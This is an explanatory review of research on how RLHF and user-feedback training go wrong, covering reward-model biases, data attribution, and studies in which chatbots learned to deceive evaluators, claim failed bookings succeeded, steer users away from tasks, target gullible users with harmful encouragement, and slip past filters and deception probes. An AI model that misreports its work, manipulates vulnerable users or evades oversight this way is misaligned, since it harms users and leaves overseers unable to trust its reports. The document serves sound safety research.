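Hahm and colleagues propose detecting alignment tampering by looking for prompts that produce two distinct kinds of answer, one of which gets higher rewards. They sampled 512 answers to each of 200 prompts and used a language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers. For each prompt, they used half the answers to find the direction that best separated high-reward answers from low-reward ones. They then tested whether the other half formed separate clusters along that direction.

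The test flagged 50 prompts for the built model and two for an ordinary model. Its AUROC for finding prompts with the trigger phrase was 0.74, meaning it ranked a random prompt with the phrase above a random prompt without it 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The paper also reports a false positive rate of 56%. This seems to be the share of flagged prompts that were false alarms (28 out of 50), since the paper gives the test's precision as 0.44. The test missed 44% of the prompts that contained the trigger phrase. One likely reason for the false alarms is that the reward model also separates good answers from bad ones when none has the trait. The test may still be useful for screening, because the trigger was the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts.

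Removing the trait without losing quality proved difficult. Hahm and colleagues tried three kinds of reward model designed to resist misleading patterns in preference data. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, RRM adds comparisons with answers taken from other prompts, and InfoRM is meant to discard information irrelevant to preferences. The table shows the results with PPO. The win rate measures quality against the starting model, and 50% means no improvement.

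| Reward model | Highest share of answers mentioning AI | Win rate reached |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | Over 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

They also repeated RLHF for five rounds, each time adding comparisons between answers from the best model so far. Because that model nearly always mentioned AI, both answers in most of the new pairs did too, so these pairs did not train the reward model to favor the word. By the fifth round, both the trait and answer quality were increasing much more slowly.

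This trade-off partly reflects how the researchers built the model. It produced few good answers without the trait, so a method that avoided the trait also had to avoid most of the good answers. A model that could write good answers with or without the trait might lose less quality. The project page for *Alignment Tampering* concludes that changing the reward model isn't enough, and that developers probably need to separate quality from the trait when they generate answers, collect preferences or train the model. For instance, they could ask raters to compare two versions of an answer that differ only in the trait.

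### A similar case in ordinary training

Nobody has shown that alignment tampering arises naturally, and Hahm and colleagues leave the question open. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a related problem in ChatGPT. Starting with GPT‑5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

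OpenAI compared answers to the same problems with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers that contained them. The habit of using these words also spread to answers without that personality, where the reward didn't apply. OpenAI attributes this to transfer from the Nerdy training, and explains that reusing a model's outputs as training data can reinforce such a habit. It found many examples with creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT‑5.5, which had the habit although it never offered the Nerdy personality.

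In this case the reward favored answers that used words like "goblin", but it's unclear whether it favored the words themselves. Those answers may also have been more playful, which the reward was meant to encourage. OpenAI could separate the two effects by scoring pairs of equally playful answers that differ only in these words.

### Raters whose judgment changes

A rater's choices may change with fatigue or distress, even if the answers stay the same. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained psychological strain may come to prefer answers that validate a user's feelings immediately and without conditions. They present no data from raters to support this hypothesis. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate content or label it for safety, not from people who compare chatbot answers.

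They use a simple formula to show how such a change could affect training:

p = p₀ + f × δ

Here p₀ is the chance that raters who aren't under strain would choose the validating answer, f is the share of comparisons made under strain, and δ is how much strain changes that chance. If strain affects 20% of comparisons and adds 15 percentage points, the overall chance rises by 3 points. In a Bradley-Terry reward model, an increase from 50% to 53% raises the validating answer's reward by 0.12 relative to the other answer's. Training at an optimization strength of 1 would multiply the validating answer's odds relative to the other answer by 1.13, and a strength of 10 would multiply them by 3.3.

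Random changes in mood tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a shift in one direction doesn't, so hiring more raters under the same conditions won't remove it. Shared conditions also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within a group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Checking whether raters agree with each other could miss the shift entirely, and so could testing the reward model on other choices by the same people.

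Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that compares chatbots' answers to 200 prompts about grief, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions. They predict that immediate, unconditional validation will be concentrated in answers to distressed users. But they acknowledge that such a pattern wouldn't identify the cause. Developers may have deliberately trained the model to respond this way, or its validating answers may have been better in other respects.

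To test this explanation, researchers would need records that companies rarely release. These include an anonymous ID for each rater, the time of each choice, what the rater had already seen, their workload and breaks, and how the company assigned tasks. Researchers would also need to know when the model or the rating instructions changed. The explanation would gain support if the same raters chose validating answers more often as they saw more distressing material, after controlling for topic, model version and instructions. Stable choices would weaken it.

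Rater IDs would also show whether a shift in feedback came from a change in who was rating, as can happen when users leave a chatbot. Raters' preferences differ, so a change in raters can change the feedback. Movva and colleagues used rater IDs in the Community Alignment dataset to estimate that 18% of its raters preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, although raters overall strongly preferred lists.

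To isolate the effect of the raters' state more directly, researchers could randomly assign raters to work on either neutral or distressing material, then give both groups the same pairs of answers. A consistent difference between the groups' choices would have to come from the raters rather than the answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that studies that induce stress need ethical review because they could retraumatize participants.

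### Preferences the reward model starts with

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and some of the reward model's preferences may come from that language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma base models on the same comparisons with the same settings. Those based on Llama tended to give relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those based on Gemma favored words about love and relationships. The base models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

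Christian and colleagues measured these preferences with one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is, so the results don't show how much the difference matters in longer conversations. But their method can serve as a control. If a developer trains two reward models on the same comparisons and only the one based on Gemma favors a trait, the raters' choices can't fully explain that preference.

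### Tracing a trait to particular comparisons

Researchers can also look for the individual comparisons that taught a model a behavior, then retrain the model without them. As *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes, real datasets don't include a record of which examples caused which behaviors, so tests of these methods usually rely on planted examples.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) instead examines a behavior that arose by itself. After DPO, the open model OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, if the request included an instruction about format or length. The researchers subtracted the model's internal activity on the old refusals from its activity on the new, compliant answers. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they also subtracted the activity on the rejected answer from the activity on the preferred one. They then ranked the pairs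 by how closely these differences matched the first. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

They then changed the data and repeated DPO from the same starting point.

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
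| Leave out the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

Removing the pairs is the clearest test of whether they contributed to the behavior. Swapping them also teaches the model to refuse, so it could reduce harmful answers even if the original pairs hadn't contributed to them. The result for the four models suggests the source of the answers mattered, but leaving those models out also removed their comparisons, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the answers from the effect of the choices between them.

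Movva and colleagues changed raters' votes without changing the answers being compared. Chatbot Arena's voters often preferred unsafe answers to refusals, so the researchers reversed up to 1,000 of these votes and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), with no loss of overall performance. The changed votes must have caused the improvement, since the answers stayed the same.

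In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) look for unwanted patterns before training by identifying concepts that distinguish preferred from rejected answers. Developers can then choose which concepts the model shouldn't learn. To test ways of blocking a concept, the researchers planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the training data. Subtracting a score for the trait from the reward substantially reduced the trait, as did prompting the model to show it during training. The prompt was meant to produce the trait itself, so that training would do less to make it a general habit. Removing individual words or word fragments associated with the trait was less reliable for broad traits.

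Some traits may not come from any identifiable set of examples. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 on example answers and used several methods to find the examples behind seven behaviors. For most behaviors, with refusal the main exception, removing the top 10% of those examples worked no better than removing 10% at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid," yet the model kept using such phrases after filtering.

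Most of the behaviors also appeared when Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems. They suspect that the model had already learned many of them as part of acting like an assistant, and that fine-tuning only brought them out. They used a small sample of example answers rather than comparisons, so filtering might work better on preference data, as it did for Goodfire. But a developer who finds a trait after RLHF should also check whether the model had it before any rater saw its answers.

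## Training on the approval of people who can be misled

A traveler who believes a chatbot has booked their flight will probably thank it, even if the booking failed. A chatbot trained on such reactions may learn to convince users that a flight is booked instead of booking it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots this way to find out what else they would learn. Language models simulated all the users, so the study shows what training does when users react in certain ways, but not how many real people react that way.

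### Four kinds of conversation

The researchers chose situations in which they expected approval to reward bad behavior.

| Conversation | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants encouragement for something harmful, such as gambling, theft or drug use | Give the encouragement, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | The user wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see this | Claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
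| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | The user asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. A copy of the model rated its replies on a scale of 1 to 10 from the user's point of view, except in the advice conversations, where GPT-4o-mini rated them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 different conversation openings.

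Language models were bad at giving an occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so Williams and colleagues derived these from the ratings. In each round, the top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. Unlike DPO, KTO doesn't need two answers to the same prompt, so it suits the feedback that companies get from users. The retrained chatbot then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising.

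The original chatbot behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, apart from some in which users asked for advice. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction considers selling medication from her pharmacy to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot calls this a temporary loan and advises her to watch the inventory so nobody notices. Training also made Google's Gemma 2 models more harmful, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

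The advice conversations are the least realistic. Simulated users who went ahead with the harmful action had a good experience and rated the chatbot's later replies more highly, a setup that Williams and colleagues acknowledge is artificial. The result shows that a chatbot can learn to change what people do when their actions affect its ratings, but not that a harmful action such as smoking leads real people to give higher ratings.

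Williams and colleagues call all of this "feedback gaming". They reserve "tampering" for deeper or more lasting changes to users, such as to their preferences.

### Singling out 2% of users

Most people who ask a therapist about their drinking don't want to be told to drink more, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy chatbot's users into two groups. One group, whose profiles described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The other group, described as independent, rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else sound advice.

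Invented ratings show why this pays.

| Chatbot's behavior | Gullible users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 4 | 7 | 6.94 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for gullible users only | 9 | 7 | 7.04 |

The third policy scores highest, but only 0.1 points above the first. A developer watching the average rating would hardly notice the difference.

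The chatbot needs some clue to tell gullible users from the others. With these ratings, encouragement scores higher on average only if the user is more likely than not to be gullible. Without a clue, the chance of that is 2%. If 90% of gullible users and 1% of the others mention that they always trust the chatbot, a user who mentions it has about a 65% chance of being gullible, so encouraging that user scores higher on average.

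Further experiments used equal numbers of users who rewarded encouragement and users who didn't, and almost any clue was enough for the chatbot to tell them apart. When the profiles differed only in the user's favorite color, the chatbot learned to encourage users who liked red. It learned this faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible, perhaps because that description makes a safety-trained model more careful at first. When the researchers removed the profiles and made the opening messages hard to tell apart, the chatbot struggled to distinguish the groups in a single exchange but did so easily over two. When both groups began with identical messages, it had to rely on their later replies and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded encouragement and 20% of those with the others.

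Paid annotators are harder to target, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer and can learn only what works on annotators in general. A chatbot that remembers its users has much more information about them, which it can also use to help them in ways that suit them.

### Why benchmarks and filters missed it

Standard tests barely detected the change. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two sycophancy benchmarks from Sharma and colleagues and on RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether a model completes sentences offensively. Even models trained entirely on exploitable users often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of the therapy users were exploitable, the trained models' scores did not differ from the original's.

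Benchmarks like these use quiz questions, poems and unfinished sentences. None of their prompts involve a user who has a gambling problem and trusts the chatbot completely, so they don't trigger the behavior. Sampling real conversations would work better but could still miss such users. If they account for 2% of conversations, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of them.

The first remedy tried was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when safety data made up 75% of the total, it did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy conversations. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

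The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations it classified as harmful before the chatbot trained on them. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cutoff, and a version that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. The filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly the best.

In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to steer users away from booking, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding an error was deceptive. Users would eventually have discovered a missing ticket, but might never have found out why the chatbot had discouraged them. The agent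 in the simulated apple-collecting world similarly learned to evade a detector it was trained against.

In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the chatbot still became harmful. Williams and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had generalized from borderline examples that the filter let through.

The researchers also asked a trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before it answered. The chatbot almost always argued that the harmful advice was good for the user, and often seemed willing to deceive people for their supposed benefit. In one extreme test, the user's profile included a statement that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user. Only one of 20 answers advised against taking it. Training had never rewarded the written reasoning, but the reasoning had changed to fit the behavior.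 The reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answers, so it is weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

The study did not confirm that planning further ahead makes manipulation worse. When the researchers optimized over up to ten steps of a conversation, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method.

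### How often people approved wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well real people could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF.

In the first task, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to test it. Evaluators in both tasks didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

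Wen and colleagues used PPO to train models with about 7 billion parameters. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because the students usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after RLHF | Evaluators' overall error rate, before → after |
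|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, reward from two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so they don't depend on which version was more accurate. Overall approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points, in the order of the table, while accuracy hardly changed. A company that tracked only approval would have seen an improvement in all three cases.

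In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Training raised their error rate by 15.6 points but raised approval by only 6.0. If the model's accuracy stayed the same, 10.8 points of the additional errors came from wrong answers that the evaluators now approved, and the other 4.8 came from right answers that they now rejected.

The evaluators took at least as much care after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the story model, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests. Most evaluators made more errors after RLHF (71%, 76% and 90% in the three settings), so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

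Their comments suggest how RLHF changed the models. Both versions of the story model invented evidence, but the original model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and its argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After RLHF, the model argued consistently and supported its claims with made-up quotations and statistics. After RLHF, the programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so the students relied on their tests. In one example, its program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but such programs often failed the student's first test.

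Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were actually correct. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception, on the models trained with RLHF. It did little better than chance, although a similar probe had almost perfectly detected a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

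### A replication that gave the opposite result

Wen and colleagues presented their setup as ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) dispute this. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and Carroll also co-led the study with simulated users. They had planned to build on Wen and colleagues' experiment when they noticed that their copy of the story model gave the same choice, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

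The training code cut each story off after about 480 tokens. According to GPT-4o, between 86% and 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, without any of the story. Since the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, there was little for the model to learn except how to argue more convincingly.

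Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering.

| Training setup | Accuracy before RLHF | Accuracy after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Original | About 52% | About 50% |
| Full story, newer model, written reasoning | 49% | 72% |

A further run kept the newer model and the written reasoning but cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the story. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the older model or the lack of written reasoning must have contributed to the original pattern.

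The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. Training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that experiment or the story experiment with the other reward model.

The replication also didn't repeat the test with human evaluators. The corrected model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody has measured how convincing those wrong answers were. The replication shows that this reward can make a model more accurate when the necessary information is available, but not that people would judge such a model's mistakes correctly.

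Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators often can't check long documents. That is true of many rating tasks, but the paper didn't mention that the model itself saw only a fragment of the story. Its measurements of the evaluators are still valid, and they show that RLHF can make wrong answers considerably more convincing to real people. But the conditions were unusually favorable to that result, so we can't assume the effect would be as large for chatbots that have the information they need.

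### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The readers in that experiment could in principle have found the right answer with more time, but the user of a booking chatbot can't, because the error never appears on the screen. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what RLHF learns from evaluators in this position.

Let s be everything that happened, G(s) its true value to the evaluator, and O(s) the part the evaluator sees. The evaluator forms a belief B about what might have happened and rates the average value of those possibilities:

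apparent value of s = Σ_s′ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

Standard RLHF assumes that people rate G(s). With enough comparisons, it actually learns the apparent value and trains the policy to maximize it.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software while the evaluator reads a log. The agent can install it normally, use a command that hides any error messages, or skip the installation. Hiding errors makes later repairs harder, so the agent loses a point for it. An empty log could mean that the agent skipped the installation or that it hid a failure. The numbers here are invented, and the evaluator is assumed to think a hidden failure is 20% likely and to believe any success message.

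| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal installation succeeds | Success | 6 | 6 |
| Normal installation fails | Error | −4 | −4 |
| Installation with hidden errors succeeds | Success | 5 | 6 |
| Installation with hidden errors fails | Nothing | −5 | −1 |
| Agent skips the installation | Nothing | 0 | −1 |

If half of all installations succeed, installing normally has a true average value of 1, and the evaluator perceives the same value. Hiding errors has a true average value of 0, but the evaluator perceives 2.5, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide them. This result would reverse if the evaluator believed that more than 80% of empty logs came from hidden failures.

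An evaluator who is too suspicious causes a different problem. In another of the paper's examples, a successful installation normally prints nothing to the log. If the evaluator assumes that no output means the agent did nothing, the agent gets higher ratings by printing a long, detailed log, even though the evaluator would rather not read it.

Lang and colleagues prove that these two problems cover every case. For any policy,

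average apparent value − average true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

where overestimation is the amount by which an outcome looks better than it is, and underestimation the amount by which it looks worse. Compare the truly best policy with the one RLHF prefers, and suppose that neither is best by the other's standard. The policy RLHF prefers looks better and is worse, so the left side of the equation must be larger for it. Overestimation must therefore be higher, underestimation must be lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and it also applies to DPO.

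This problem can arise even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive. It would disappear if evaluators knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, because they could then estimate its true average value without looking at the log.

A developer who knows what evaluators believe can correct for those beliefs when training on their ratings. Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four tiny simulations with synthetic evaluators. Standard training never found the best action, while the corrected version found it three times, once by luck. The correction can't recover information that the ratings don't contain. In the installation example, a success message looks the same whether or not the agent was hiding errors, so ratings can't show how much the evaluator would object to the hiding. Developers would also have to know what real evaluators believe, which varies from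 person to person.

### Thanks for failed tasks

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) shows how training on approval can damage a model even if the model never learns to mislead anyone. A small language model from the Qwen3 family worked on 30 tasks a day. A separate model read simulated users' reactions and decided which attempts they had approved, and each night the first model trained on those attempts.

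In one set of experiments, the model handled customer service for an airline and a shop. Gemini 3 Flash played the customers, who could read the conversation but couldn't see the database that recorded whether their requests had gone through. One customer asked the model to cancel all their flights and thanked it warmly even though it had failed to do so. The second model interpreted such reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures.

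After 30 days, the 1.7-billion-parameter model that learned from customers completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. A comparison model trained only on real successes also fell, to 13%, so part of the drop had another cause. With three runs of each model, the overall difference between them was not statistically significant. The gap was much larger on airline tasks alone, where the comparison model completed 35% and the model that learned from customers completed 2%.

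Kongsilp also tested a simulated shop in which users knew whether they had got the right product. Some users whose request had failed politely thanked the model for trying and left, and an early version of the judge counted this as approval. In three of five runs, the model trained on one to three such failures on the first night, almost completely stopped buying anything, and never recovered.

A stricter judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and messages from users giving up for approval, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. Kongsilp had designed it after seeing the earlier failures, and its instructions included an example almost identical to one of them, so this wasn't an independent test. After two weeks, four of five models scored between 53 and 60 out of 100, close to the 63 scored by models trained on true outcomes.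 By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of their lessons were failures. The cause of this decline is unknown.

Kongsilp concludes that a system should rely on a user's judgment of a result only when the user can check it. Reading customers' reactions more accurately would not have helped the airline model, because the customers themselves were mistaken.

### Ratings from real users

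The GPT‑4o update of April 2025 is evidence from a real product. OpenAI reports that the updated model flattered people, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company had added user ratings to the reward. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that these ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes its changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

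According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's automated evaluations before the launch did not detect the update's sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but their instructions were to assess tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. Users who tried the model in a live comparison liked it, and OpenAI released the update.

That comparison was a poor check on this risk. If a model has learned to win approval by flattering people, the flattery will look like an improvement in a test that measures approval. The testers' unease was more informative because it didn't depend on whether the flattered user was pleased.

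Researchers could separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the effects of OpenAI's other changes by training two copies of the same model, one with the ratings and one without, and measuring sycophancy in both.

Experiments with people show that sycophantic advice can earn better ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers didn't train a model on these ratings, but a reward model trained on them could learn to score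 sycophantic answers higher.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzes 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' view of reality, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. The people who have such conversations may simply be more generous raters, but a reward model trained on the ratings would learn from the correlation whatever its cause.

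These real cases are much milder than the simulated ones. None of them shows a deployed chatbot that learned to identify vulnerable users and treat them differently. But an average rating or a standard benchmark would probably not reveal such a chatbot, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist.

### What OpenAI changed

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI kept user feedback as a training signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. It said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised users more control over how ChatGPT behaves.

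Waiting longer gives people time to discover some mistakes. A traveler who praised the chatbot may change their mind later at the airport. But waiting doesn't help someone who never learns that the chatbot talked them out of a trip because its booking tool was broken. And a system that maximizes satisfaction over months has more opportunity to change what satisfies people, as in the example of Alice, who ends up content with fast food.

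For some tasks, developers can avoid the problem by checking the outcome directly. For example, an airline's records show whether a booking exists, whatever the traveler believes. But no record shows whether a chatbot gave good advice about a marriage, and people often ask for that kind of advice because they don't trust their own judgment.

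## Influence on what users ask for next

A chatbot can influence its feedback even if nobody trains it on ratings. Users direct a deployed chatbot with instructions, which they write partly in response to its earlier answers.

### Where the influence enters

Suppose a bakery owner asks an assistant why sales fell in March. The assistant reports that bread sold worst, leaves out that roadworks closed the street for a week, and offers to draft a discount. The owner hadn't planned a discount but asks for the draft. The assistant writes it and asks whether the discount should run for one week or two. The owner tells the assistant to run it for two.

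The owner gave all three instructions freely, but the assistant's output shaped the second and third. Its report affected what the owner believed about the problem, its offer proposed one solution, and its question left out the option of no discount. Researchers could measure this influence by comparing the owner's later instructions with those the owner would have given under a baseline, such as a report without the offer.

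*Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House* (2026), a study of smart-home reminders, describes an early version of its system that always asked whether to give a reminder "just this once, or every time". The researchers concluded that this choice limited how users thought about frequency. For example, neither option suits someone who wants a reminder only on rainy days.

Search results can also affect what people look for next. In *The Power of Framing*, Poudel, Milkowski and Weninger (2025) had 600 people search for news in six rounds. In each round, participants typed a query, saw three headlines and picked one to read. Poudel and colleagues compared the meanings of the queries and headlines numerically, and attributed about 65% of the direction of each new query to the previous query and 35% to the chosen headline.

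But people pick headlines that already interest them, so part of the 35% probably reflects interests they had before the search. Those interests could also explain why new queries were closer to the headlines people had picked than to randomly shuffled ones, because shuffled headlines match people's interests less well. The randomized part of the experiment is better evidence. When people were assigned to headlines about conflict or political strategy, their next queries were less similar to the headline they had picked than the control group's were.

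### Trials lasting days or weeks

Longer trials have tested whether using an assistant changes what people want from it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of a chatbot that differed in how much they behaved like a friend. The researchers created these versions by adding a pattern to the model's internal activity or subtracting it. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

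At the end of the study, people who used the friendlier versions wanted future AI companionship more than people who used the colder versions, by 5.8 points out of 100 after adjustment for their answers at the start. Talking about emotional topics instead of British politics raised this score by 7.5 points. The friendlier versions' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, so enjoyment doesn't explain the growing demand for companionship. People who used the friendlier versions also agreed more that AI is actually conscious, by 4.9 points.

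Neither effect appeared in a separate trial, in which 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. This suggests that repeated use matters, but Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two trials. The main trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the 5.8-point gap could come partly from a fall in demand among people with the colder versions.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a group without AI. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal dilemmas with one of three versions of GPT-4o in 12 sessions or had no sessions. One version affirmed users' views, another stayed neutral and the third challenged them.

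People were more inclined to seek advice from close friends and family than from their chatbot. Compared with the neutral version, the affirming version narrowed this gap by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.19 standard deviations. People who used the affirming version were also 0.20 standard deviations less satisfied with their social lives, though they spent no less time with others. Both groups used a chatbot, so these figures measure the effect of affirmation, not of using AI. The effect may be smaller in everyday use because the researchers chose dilemmas in which uncritical support could do harm.

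Many assistants now remember earlier conversations, which could increase their influence. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot either remembered earlier sessions, had a summary of an intake survey, or had no personal information. Personalization had some effect on how people sought advice and shared information. But several changes, including in how close people felt to the chatbot, came mainly with repeated exposure, whichever version they used.

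All three groups used a chatbot, so the trial can't rule out other causes of those changes, such as answering the same questions every day. The researchers also planned the trial to detect differences of 0.30 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed effects as small as those Ibrahim and colleagues found.

### Asking people before and after

In two experiments, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, recorded participants' preferences before the conversations began. Participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned them to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice, and asked which they would choose in future.

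In a separate trial with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice, and asked them before and after the trial whether they would choose AI to talk about personal issues. The table's starting figures for the five-minute conversations are calculated from the reported numbers of participants.

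| Assigned to | Would choose AI before | Would choose AI after |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes with an AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Five minutes with a stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% |
| 28 days of personal topics | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| 28 days of topics of their choice | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| 28 days of non-personal topics | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Shi and colleagues emphasize the gap between 70.1% and 45.5% after the short conversations. The starting figures show that most of this gap came from people who turned away from AI after talking to a stranger. Talking to an AI barely changed the overall share who chose AI, but it made people who had first chosen a human more likely to choose AI than talking to a stranger did. Assignment wasn't fully random, because people whom the software couldn't match with a stranger within three minutes talked to the AI instead.

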